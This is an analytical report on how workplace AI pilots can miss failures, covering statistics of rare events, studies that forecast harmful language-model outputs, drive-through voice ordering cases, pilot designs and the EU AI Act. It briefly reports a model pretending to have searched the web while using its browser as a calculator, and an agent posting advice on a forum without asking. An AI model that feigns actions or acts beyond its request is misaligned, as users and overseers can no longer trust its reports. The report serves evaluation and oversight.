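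An earlier trial might well have shown that the agent would post without asking, since that takes only an ordinary request and access to the forum. It would have been less likely to show the consequences, because participants in a small trial know the agent is experimental and may check its advice, while a colleague who finds the same advice on a forum may not. A survey of only the agent's users would also have missed the person who acted on its answer.

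No public record connects any of these incidents to a pilot that reported good results, so they are evidence of how trials miss failures but not proven cases of it.

### When a rollout reduces misuse

Formal rollout can also replace improper use, because someone with an approved assistant has less reason to paste work into a personal ChatGPT account. Netskope, a security company that monitors how its customers' staff use online services, reported a large shift of this kind during 2025.

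| Share of generative AI users who used | A year earlier | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | 78% | 47% |
| Accounts managed by their employer | 25% | 62% |
| Both | 4% | 9% |

The fall in the first row is encouraging, but the number of people using generative AI tripled in the average organisation over the same period. An organisation that had 100 users a year earlier, 78 of them with personal accounts, would now have 300 users, and the number with personal accounts would have nearly doubled to 141.

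Detected breaches of data rules doubled while prompts rose sixfold, so detected breaches per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Detected breaches per user fell by a third. Netskope thinks the doubling understates the problem because half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for these tools. Undetected breaches certainly make the total too low, but they would distort the trend only if the undetected share had changed, and Netskope gives no evidence on whether it did.

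Several other things changed at once, so it is hard to credit the improvement to the approved accounts alone. For instance, 90% of organisations block at least some AI tools outright. Organisations that pay for monitoring may also manage AI better than others. However, Netskope sells products that control the use of AI, so it has no commercial reason to exaggerate an improvement.

In an average month, Netskope detected breaches by 3% of generative AI users, far below the 48% who told Gillespie and colleagues that they had uploaded company information at some time. But the yearly share could be anywhere from 3%, if the same people are responsible each month, to 36%, if they are always different. Source code accounted for 42% of the breaches and regulated data, such as personal, financial or health records, for 32%. A pilot among policy staff would contain almost no source code, so it would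 reveal little about the most common type of breach.

Evaluators can easily miss the benefit of replacing unapproved tools, because recorded misuse of a new assistant starts at zero. In a hypothetical company, staff paste customer data into public chatbots 100 times a month. After the rollout, they do so 30 times a month and paste it into the approved assistant another 50 times, which also breaks company rules. The assistant's logs show misuse rising from 0 to 50, although the total has fallen from 100 to 80 and most of the data now stays with a supplier under contract. The company could see the improvement only if it had counted how often staff pasted customer data into public chatbots before the rollout.

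## Rare failures, edge cases and the amount of use

Even a pilot with none of the problems described so far can miss a serious fault if its participants do not use the tool often enough to encounter it. It is most likely to miss faults that appear only in edge cases.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that one use ends in a serious failure. If uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting through n uses without any failure is:

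(1 − p)^n

An evaluator whose pilot had no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or, taking logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000.

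The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. That paper limits the rule to n above 30, because the approximation is loose for small numbers. For 30 uses the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%, but for 10 uses the figures are 26% and 30%.

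### From a clean pilot to a year of use

In an invented organisation of 20,000 people, an AI assistant fails seriously once in every 200,000 uses. The pilot gives it to 500 people, who each use it four times a day for 60 working days:

uses in the pilot = 500 × 4 × 60 = 120,000

At that rate the evaluators should expect 0.6 failures, and the chance that they record none is e^(−0.6), or 55%. The organisation then gives the assistant to everyone for a year of 220 working days:

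uses in a year = 20,000 × 4 × 220 = 17.6 million

This produces about 88 serious failures a year from a tool that was more likely than not to have none in its pilot.

The evaluators saw no failures in 120,000 uses, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of 1 in 40,000 on the true failure rate. At that rate the workforce would have 440 failures a year, so the evaluators' result is compatible with anywhere from 0 to 440 failures a year.

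The number of people and the length of the pilot matter only through the total amount of use:

upper bound on failures after rollout = 3 × (uses after rollout / uses in the pilot)

In the example, a year of rollout has about 147 times as many uses as the pilot. The pilot would need as many uses as the whole workforce makes in a year to lower the upper bound to three failures a year. Even a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once would take 600,000 uses, or a 60-day pilot with 2,500 people.

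A selection effect multiplies these figures. If the general workforce fails 2.25 times as often as the pilot group, as in the earlier example of keen volunteers, the expected number of failures rises from 88 to 198 and the upper bound from 440 to 990.

Unnoticed failures weaken the bound in the same way. If participants notice and report only one serious failure in five, the 120,000 uses provide as much evidence as 24,000 uses with full reporting. The upper bound on the serious failure rate then rises to 1 in 8,000, or 2,200 failures a year.

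In the Department for Business and Trade pilot, 1,000 licence holders averaged 72 actions each, or 72,000 in total. If none had ended in a serious failure, the rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 24,000. But the dashboard counted actions without recording whether the output was right. The task-by-task evidence came from 300 diaries, which logged 1,424 tasks. For a failure that only a diary would reveal, the bound is about 1 in 475, some fifty times weaker.

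### An upper bound is not a forecast

Given the pilot's record, 440 is the highest plausible number of failures, and a manager who budgets for it as the expected number could reject a tool that is safe enough. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds "may backfire" in this way when people use them in later predictions or decisions. It recommends starting with what is already known about the failure rate, updating that with the new data, and accounting for the full range of uncertainty in the decision.

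When the data contain no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the starting assumption. One common default treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 120,000 uses without a failure, it gives an average estimate of 1 in 120,000, or 147 failures a year. Another common default gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 100%, which halves the estimate to about 73 a year. Neither default uses knowledge of the tool. A supplier's count of failures among its other customers would be a better basis for the starting assumption, if the supplier will share it.

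Adding several upper bounds together makes the estimate even more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the evaluators look for eight kinds of serious failure in 120,000 uses and find none. Each kind has an upper bound of 440 a year, so the eight bounds add up to 3,520. But the upper bound for all eight kinds combined is still 440, because none of them occurred.

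### Failures that cluster

The rule of three assumes that each use is an independent test, which is rarely true at work. One person tends to ask for the same things, about the same files, in the same way. The 240 uses by one pilot participant therefore test a narrower range of situations than one use each by 240 people.

Suppose that one employee in 1,000 regularly handles a type of document that the assistant misreads, and that this causes a serious failure about once a week for each of them. The invented organisation has 20 such people, who together experience 880 failures over a year of 44 working weeks. That is one failure in every 20,000 uses across the organisation.

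| | Chance that the pilot records no failure |
|---|---|
| The failures fall on random uses | 0.2% |
| The failures fall on one employee in 1,000 | 61% |

Because the failures are concentrated in a few people, the pilot's result depends mostly on whether any of those people got a licence. With 500 licences, there is a 61% chance that none did. If the failures were spread at random, the pilot would have six on average and almost certainly at least one.

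The evaluators should then apply the rule to people. If none of the 500 people is affected, the upper bound is 0.6% of staff, or 120 of 20,000 employees, each with a failure every week. Spreading the same 120,000 uses across 2,000 people for 15 days each would cut the chance of missing the problem to about 15%.

When a pilot does include an affected person, that person will see the failure about 12 times in 60 days, so a single complaint can be very informative. But the organisation will learn of the problem only if that person reports it, and someone whose assistant fails every week may stop using it and never answer the survey.

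Failures also cluster by task. For some of the tasks that Department for Business and Trade staff recorded, the table gives an upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from the number of times staff recorded the task and assuming it went well every time.

| Task | Times recorded | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 234 | 1.3% |
| Writing an email | 167 | 1.8% |
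| Data analysis | 48 | 6% |
| Reviewing code | 17 | 16% |
| Scheduling | 14 | 19% |

The bottom two bounds are too wide to be very useful, even though 72,000 actions sounds like a large pilot. A pilot may also miss some tasks entirely because of when it runs. The department's pilot ended in December, so it included no work on closing the government's accounts at the end of March.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

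An evaluator can learn more from a limited number of prompts by measuring how close each one comes to causing a failure. A language model's answers usually involve some randomness, so a prompt may produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, and testing it once would almost certainly show a success.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, predicted failures at volumes of use they had not tested. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the share of its responses that show the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably as the set gets larger. With each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by roughly the same factor.

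In a hypothetical example, an evaluator finds that the worst of 100 prompts fails 0.1% of the time and the worst of 1,000 fails 1%. The base-10 logarithms of these rates are −3 and −2, so the factor is −2/−3, or two-thirds.

| Number of prompts | Logarithm | Failure rate of the worst prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 5% | Forecast |
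| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% | Forecast |

The method fits a line through the ten riskiest prompts in the test set. It assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, and that the riskiest ones follow a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, the forecast is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test set.

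Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

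An employer would probably care more about the chance that at least one response among all the prompts goes wrong. Forecasts of that chance from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, so they might help to rank risks but are too imprecise to predict a number of incidents. The researchers tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, because checking anything larger was too expensive. The invented pilot needs a forecast across about two orders of magnitude.

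The first assumption is a problem for pilots because the prompts come from the people and teams who took part. If nobody in the pilot held a meeting in Welsh, the evaluator has no Welsh prompt to repeat. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of prompts people send, but not in the kinds of prompt. The method also measures what the tool does and doesn't measure whether users would notice.

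OpenAI has tried to forecast failures from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, the predicted rates correlated strongly with the real ones (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most were within a factor of two to five of them.

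The largest error for the newest model was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but it was more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

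The researchers note that even a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million (the chance is about 10%). They also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, which are common in office work. Still, an organisation could use the same idea when a supplier updates its assistant, by replaying prompts from the pilot through the new version.

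Other researchers run fewer tests by searching where failures are likely and then correcting for the search. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a deliberately unsafe version of a model, counts its harmful answers, and weights each one by how much less likely the original is to give it. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. Making that version requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial assistant don't normally have.

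*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviours occur using only the model's replies. The method divides a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long answer, and one in ten of those a runaway answer, the chance of a runaway answer is 1 in 1,000, but each step needs only a few hundred tests. The researchers could estimate how often models produced extremely long output with as few as 200 tests. But they generated the prompts artificially, and warn that their results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

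*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimating how often rare events occur can lead evaluators to miss real failures, while overestimating it causes false alarms and wastes auditors' time. An evaluator needs to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

A company can also test its agents on simulated conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for its customer-service agents, in batches of 100 conversations that each take under ten minutes. The tests found a faulty configuration and failures when agents called other software. They catch common faults quickly, but 100 conversations without a failure still leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, and a 3% rate would mean a great many failures at a bank of Nubank's size. The simulation also replaces any tool that would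 change a customer's records with made-up responses, so it cannot show what happens in the bank's own systems.

### Voice ordering after the trial

Some of the best-documented recent rollouts of AI to people who did not ask for it are at fast-food chains. Their voice assistants take drive-through orders from whoever turns up, so edge cases come from customers as well as staff.

Taco Bell's parent company, Yum! Brands, had tested its assistant for more than two years when it announced a wider rollout in July 2024. Yum! Brands (2024) reported that the assistant was then running in more than 100 restaurants in 13 states. The company listed better order accuracy and shorter waits among the assistant's benefits but gave no figures for either.

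By August 2025 Taco Bell had an AI drive-through assistant in more than 500 restaurants, and videos of its mistakes had gone viral. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes one customer who apparently crashed the system with that order. In another clip, the assistant repeatedly asked a man who had ordered a large Mountain Dew what he wanted to drink with it. Taco Bell's chief digital officer, Dane Mathews, said that people were sometimes better placed to take orders, especially when restaurants were busy.

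This case comes close to being a hidden failure. The company reported good results from its trial, though only in general terms, and the problems became public after the rollout. The difference between trial and rollout explains the water order well, because a prank needs a customer who expects to meet an AI, and expansion and publicity both make that more likely. Trouble at busy times is harder to explain this way, since two years of testing in 100 restaurants must have included many busy lunchtimes. The company may have known about that weakness and accepted it, in which case nothing was hidden.

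The trial may also have handled too few orders to reveal the failure. Taco Bell said the assistant had successfully processed two million orders by then. If the trial had handled a fifth of them, it would have had a 67% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million orders. The company has not published how many orders the trial handled.

Taco Bell continued the rollout after the setback, and by July 2026 it was using AI ordering in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*).

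In a similar trial, McDonald's tested voice ordering with IBM in more than 100 restaurants, but it ended the two-year partnership in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The BBC reported that the system had added bacon to one person's ice cream and hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to another's order. These failures were not hidden, because they appeared during the trial and the company stopped. The two trials were about the same size and length, which suggests that how a company responds to early errors can matter as much as how many it sees.

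McDonald's has since decided to try again. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the company will introduce a system called ArchIQ, starting in the United States in 2027, that will take orders and weigh bags before they leave the window. If the company compares each bag's weight with the order, it could catch some errors that neither the customer nor the crew notices, but it would still miss an order that was recorded wrongly and then filled as recorded.

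Unusually, the chain Checkers & Rally's has published how much its AI assistant is used. The assistant takes 1.1 million orders a month, and the orders that need help from the crew have fallen by half since January, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). In two months it handles more orders than Taco Bell's had by August 2025. But the article does not give the starting rate, so the number of orders still needing help could be 55,000 a month if the rate fell from 10% to 5%, or 11,000 if it fell from 2% to 1%. Crews may also be stepping in less often because they trust the assistant more, and errors they don't correct aren't counted as interventions. The article describes no failure that an earlier trial missed, so the case does not meet the test.

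Ordinary demand caused the problem at Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and acknowledged that its assessment had been inadequate.

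The case does not meet the first condition for a hidden failure, because the bank is not known to have published results from a trial. The mistake was a staffing decision. A bot can answer its own calls well and still leave the remaining staff with too much work, if the calls it cannot handle are longer or if demand rises for other reasons. An evaluator who measured only the bot's calls would miss this.

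### What incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, cannot be used to measure how often pilots miss failures, because it leaves out failures that nobody reported. The Taco Bell water order is in the database, for example, and one of the reports filed under it is the text of the BBC's news story.

Incidents reach the database after several things have happened:

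number of entries = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone notices × share of those that get reported

Suppose a drive-through assistant takes 2 million orders and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. If one in 20 of those 200 failures ends up in a news story, the database gains 10 entries. An office assistant with the same failure rate and 100 million uses has 10,000 failures. If only one in 1,000 becomes news, it also adds 10 entries. The office assistant had 50 times as many failures, but counting entries would make the two tools look equally harmful.

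The database rarely has the information needed to correct for this. Companies seldom publish how often people use their tools, and the chance of news coverage depends heavily on how entertaining a failure is. For example, an order for 18,000 cups of water makes a better video than a burger missing its cheese. Journalists may also report more failures of a certain kind once the first has attracted attention, so entries can increase because interest has grown.

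Evidence about earlier pilots is also usually missing. The BBC story mentions that Taco Bell had introduced the assistant at over 500 locations since 2023, but omits the two years of testing and the company's accuracy claims. Those appear in the company's announcement, and without it nobody could apply the first condition of the test. Most incidents have no such announcement, because companies that run a pilot inside their own offices have little reason to publish the results.

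The database therefore cannot show whether hidden failures are common, and a tool's absence from it is not evidence that the tool is safe. The database is more useful as a source of edge cases. A single entry proves that a failure can happen, and an evaluator can turn it into a test in a few minutes, for instance by ordering 18,000 of one item.

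## Pilot designs that expose hidden failures

Pilot designs can expose some hidden failures before a rollout, but no single design finds all of them. Choosing staff at random does not help detect errors that nobody notices, and planting errors gives no information about teams that never joined the pilot.

| Where evidence gets lost | Remedy | Main cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
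| Who gets a licence | Random draw, with extra places for reluctant and less skilled staff | Licences that people don't use | How people would behave if they had to use the tool |
| Which teams and tasks take part | Rollout in an order set by lottery | Some teams have to wait | Harm that appears after the last team has the tool |
| Who replies and what they notice | Follow-up of people who don't reply, and planted errors | Staff time, and possibly trust | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
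| How people behave when watched | Logs and unannounced audits | Privacy, and auditors' time | Use of personal accounts |
| How much the pilot uses the tool | Expansion in stages | A slower rollout | Slow harms, and later changes by the supplier |

### Drawing staff at random

The simplest remedy for volunteer bias is to draw names at random from the whole staff list, as the Department for Business and Trade did for about 30% of its licences. But a simple draw gives small groups few places. If 5% of an organisation's staff had weak computer skills, a draw of 500 people would include about 25 of them, too few to show how they handle the AI's wrong answers. The evaluators could instead hold a separate draw for that group and give it 100 of the 500 places. To calculate an average for the whole organisation, they would then give each of those 100 people a weight of 0.25 (5% / 20%) and each of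 the others a weight of 1.19 (95% / 80%).

Reluctant staff are harder to find because no personnel record lists them. A short survey of everyone before the draw would identify many of them. It would also record people's interest in AI before they had used the tool. The Department for Work and Pensions had to ask its users to recall that interest months later.

Some people who win a licence will never open the tool. Evaluators should keep them in the results, because the rollout will include people like them, and should ask some of them why. Drawing individuals also scatters the licences across teams. In Microsoft's 66-firm experiment, Dillon and colleagues found that the median licence holder had only one close colleague with Copilot. Drawing whole teams tests shared uses better, but it requires more people for the same precision, because members of a team tend to resemble each other.

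Non-response needs a second lottery. Suppose that 320 of 1,000 licence holders answer a survey and 90% of them like the tool. The evaluators draw 100 of the other 680, pursue them by phone, and find that 60% like it. The estimate for all licence holders is then:

0.32 × 90% + 0.68 × 60% = 70%

The sample of 100 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 percentage points. This works only if nearly all of the 100 answer, so persistent calls to a few people help more than another email to everyone.

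### Reweighting an unbalanced pilot

An organisation that has already run an unbalanced pilot can reweight the answers:

weight = group's share of the workforce / group's share of the respondents

Reweighting the Australian Copilot trial using the Digital Transformation Agency's figures would give service delivery staff a weight of 25.5 / 4.0, or about 6.4, and ICT staff a weight of 5.0 / 22.3, or about 0.22. One answer from service delivery would then count as much as about 28 from ICT. The agency noted the imbalance and calculated standard errors, but did not list reweighting among its remedies.

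Reweighting makes the result less certain. About 33 service delivery respondents would determine a quarter of it, so if one of them changed from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by 0.8 percentage points instead of 0.1. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

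When applied to the job families in the agency's table, it reduces 831 answers to about 340, which increases the margin of error for a figure near 50% from 3.4 to 5.3 points.

Reweighting also cannot correct for enthusiasm that nobody measured. Suppose 70% of staff outside service delivery like the tool, and the survey measures this correctly. In service delivery, 90% of the self-nominated respondents like it, but only 50% of all service delivery staff would.

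| | Share who like the tool |
|---|---|
| Survey without weights | 71% |
| Survey with weights | 75% |
| Whole workforce | 65% |

Here the weights make the estimate worse, because they increase the influence of the group with the most volunteer bias. Evaluators could also weight by interest in AI, but only if they knew how interested the whole workforce was. Other traits that matter, such as a habit of double-checking figures, are unlikely to appear in staff records.

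### Rollout in an order set by lottery

Large organisations rarely give everyone a tool on the same day. If a lottery sets the order, the teams still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and it has five steps:

1. List every team that would get the tool, including those with messy files or doubtful managers.
2. Group the teams by type of work, then draw lots within each group to divide them into waves.
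3. Measure all the teams before any of them has the tool.
4. Give the tool to one wave at a time, and keep measuring everyone in the same way.
5. In each period, compare the teams that have the tool with those that don't.

In the invented example below, the tool saves everyone 10 minutes a day on email, but the amount of email changes with the season. The figures are minutes per day, and an asterisk marks teams that have the tool.

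| | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 60 | 45* | 40* | 55* |
| Wave 2 | 60 | 55 | 40* | 55* |
| Wave 3 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55* |

A manager who compared each wave just before and just after it got the tool would find a saving of 15 minutes in waves 1 and 2 and a loss of 5 minutes in wave 3. Comparing teams with and without the tool within period 1 or period 2 gives the correct saving of 10 minutes. The same comparison works for errors, complaints or data breaches. Because the first wave is a random sample of all teams, it should include some that an ordinary pilot would leave out.

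UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, used this design to test an AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital recruited 66 clinicians and randomly assigned them, within specialties, to three waves over 24 weeks. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day, after the researchers excluded the top 0.5% of observations. They also found less work outside normal hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant when they excluded the top 3%.

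Participants completed 99.7% of the surveys, compared with 48% at the Department for Work and Pensions, so non-response was hardly a problem. But the trial still filtered who took part, because clinicians could enter the lottery only if they were willing to use the scribe, owned an Apple mobile device and saw at least 20 patients a week. It therefore can't show how reluctant clinicians would use the scribe.

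The main difficulty is making the comparison group wait for access. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three experiments with GitHub Copilot in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the comparison group wanted access. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers team by team in random order, but the first teams were only about six weeks ahead of the last. Short comparisons like this one made the results imprecise. Across all three experiments, Copilot increased completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

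Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran even shorter tests. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week randomised test of an AI assistant among 5,940 customer service agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers a 17-day test of a more autonomous system among 647 workers. Each time, the company began giving the tool to everyone the day after the test ended, which left little time to study any failures. The four-week test included only agents with less than a year in the job, but the launch covered all agents.

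In an organisation with few teams, a lottery can by chance put most of the busy ones in the same wave. To avoid this, the organisation can restrict the draw to assignments that balance the waves. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial with 238 physicians that balanced its groups by burnout, clinic days per week and time spent on notes.

Small firms may not be able to afford these pilot designs. According to *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026), randomised rollouts are so costly to organise that the firms willing to run them tend to be large and well resourced. The paper proposes testing rollout strategies on simulated employees first. That might help a firm choose between strategies, but a simulation is unlikely to reproduce a failure that nobody has seen before.

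Once the last wave has the tool, no comparison group remains. A loss of skill that takes two years to develop would not appear in a 24-week trial. An organisation could keep a small random group without the tool for longer, but Microsoft's experience suggests the group would soon ask for it.

### Logs and audits of finished work

Before its trial, UW Health tested the scribe with 20 clinicians from June to October 2024. One of them compared it to a bullet train. Then a manual review of 797 visits found that the accuracy of diagnosis coding, which hospitals need for billing, had dropped from 79% to 35%. The hospital had simplified its note template for the scribe, and the new version no longer inserted the list of diagnoses that reminded clinicians what to document. After the hospital restored the list and retrained users, accuracy rose to 80%.

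Usage data alone probably would not have revealed this problem. In the four weeks when it surfaced, clinicians used the scribe 7 percentage points less and spent 0.43 hours more on notes, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospital's monitoring system flagged only significant changes, so the hospital needed people to read the notes.

Professional coders spent 598 hours reading notes, and the hospital then built an automated checker that ran on GPT-4o. The checker's compliance scores had a 0.97 correlation with the coders' scores, but on average it found only 66% of the diagnosis codes that they did. It may therefore track trends well but miss many individual errors.

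During the later trial, coders audited a random sample of 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, covering all 66 clinicians. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10 for coding, and notes written without it scored 5.94. Clinicians could decide when to use the scribe, so the difference may partly reflect which visits they used it for.

An office can copy this method by having auditors pick finished documents at random, without announcing the date, instead of waiting for complaints. The auditors should not know who used AI, just as the graders did not know in Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trial at the Central Bank of Ireland. Checking documents after the work is done also avoids having a visible observer, whose presence changed behaviour in the hand-washing studies.

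The audit is far more informative if the logs keep the AI's original output. If auditors check 400 outputs and find 20 errors, 12 of which survived into the finished documents, the overreliance rate is 60%. With only 20 errors, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%.

### Planting errors

Planted errors allow the missing test of whether volunteers are more careful than other staff. Suppose that evaluators plant 200 errors in the outputs of each group, and that volunteers catch 80% of them and randomly drawn staff 65%. The difference, measured in standard errors, is:

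(0.80 − 0.65) / √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) = 0.15 / 0.044 = 3.4

If the two groups were equally careful, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The gap would also matter in practice. The randomly drawn staff let through 35% of errors and the volunteers 20%, so a forecast of missed errors based on volunteers would need to rise by three-quarters. With 50 errors per group, the same gap would be only 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

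The calculation assumes that each error is an independent test, so ideally 200 people in each group would get one error apiece. If 20 people got ten errors apiece, a few careless people could have a large effect on the result. A modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers would then shrink the gap from 3.4 to about 2.5 standard errors.

Planted errors show only how people handle the kinds of error the evaluators thought of. They should range from obvious to subtle, and the test should also include correct outputs, to identify people who reject everything.

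Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar check on people who review automated decisions. Its *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that the reviewers' input is meaningful. It also advises organisations to log when reviewers override a decision and what they considered.

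Staff who discover that their employer secretly fed them false information may stop trusting the tool or the employer, and a planted error that gets into real work could hurt a customer. A fair compromise is to announce that some outputs during a set period will contain test errors, without saying which. Evaluators should use copies of past work or intercept every planted error before it leaves the office. Afterwards, they should tell each person which errors were planted. They should report results only for groups and never use them in appraisals, since people who fear punishment have good reason to refuse to take part.

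The announcement will probably make everyone check more carefully, so the measured catch rates will likely be too high. The difference between the groups is more reliable than either group's rate, if the announcement affects both about equally.

Logs raise similar consent questions. Replacing names with codes would let evaluators compare how much survey respondents and non-respondents use the tool, which the Department for Business and Trade's dashboard could not do. But in a small team, people may easily guess who a code belongs to.

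### Expanding in stages

The rule of three gives a plausible upper bound on the number of serious failures in the next stage, based on the amount of failure-free use so far. If each stage has at most five times as many uses as all earlier stages combined, that bound never exceeds 15. The table applies this to the invented organisation of 20,000 people whose assistant fails once in 200,000 uses.

| Stage | People | Uses | Upper bound if there have been no failures so far | Failures to expect at the true rate |
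|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 60 days | 500 | 120,000 | None available | 0.6 |
| Second stage, 60 days | 2,500 | 600,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Third stage, 60 days | 15,000 | 3.6 million | 15 | 18 |
| Everyone, one year | 20,000 | 17.6 million | 12 | 88 |

The second stage would probably reveal the fault, so the organisation would expect to learn of it after about three failures instead of 88, if people notice and report them. The organisation should choose the people for each stage by lottery, so that the keenest don't all go first.

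The organisation also needs to decide in advance how many failures should trigger a pause, because a threshold chosen after the failures is too easy to adjust to suit the project. Suppose it would tolerate one serious failure in 500,000 uses. If it pauses the second stage after two failures, it has an 80% chance of stopping the faulty tool but also a 34% chance of stopping a tool that just meets that standard. If it waits for four, those chances fall to 35% and 3%. The lower threshold is usually better when a pause only means investigating for a week.

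UW Health set a different kind of threshold during its first phase, expecting clinicians to use the scribe for at least 48% of eligible notes. This helped decide who got licences. Such a rule saves money, but if an organisation takes licences away from people who rarely use a tool, its later data will come from keener users.

The hospital has since expanded the scribe to 556 clinicians and aims for 800. It monitors use and documentation in rolling two-week windows, partly because the supplier can change the software without notice. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2. Monitoring therefore has to continue for as long as the tool is in use.

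Monitoring also needs a simple way for people to report incidents, whether they use the tool or only receive its output. At Meta, the employee who acted on an agent's bad advice had not asked the agent anything. Reports of errors that someone caught in time also help show how often the tool fails.

### What the law requires

The main legal duties to monitor AI at work in the European Union have not started yet. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

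| Date | Rules for organisations that use AI |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Support staff's AI literacy, and don't use banned practices such as emotion recognition in workplaces |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The literacy duty applies now, but lawmakers weakened it in July. Employers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but do not have to guarantee any particular level.

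The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties that will apply to organisations using high-risk systems. They must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
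- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting CVs as a high-risk use, but not drafting emails. If recruiters use a general assistant to rank applicants, their employer may have a high-risk use that it never approved, which is another reason to look for misuse.

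High-risk systems already in service when the rules start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must make such systems comply by August 2030. A private employer therefore has some incentive to introduce a recruitment tool before December 2027 to avoid these duties.

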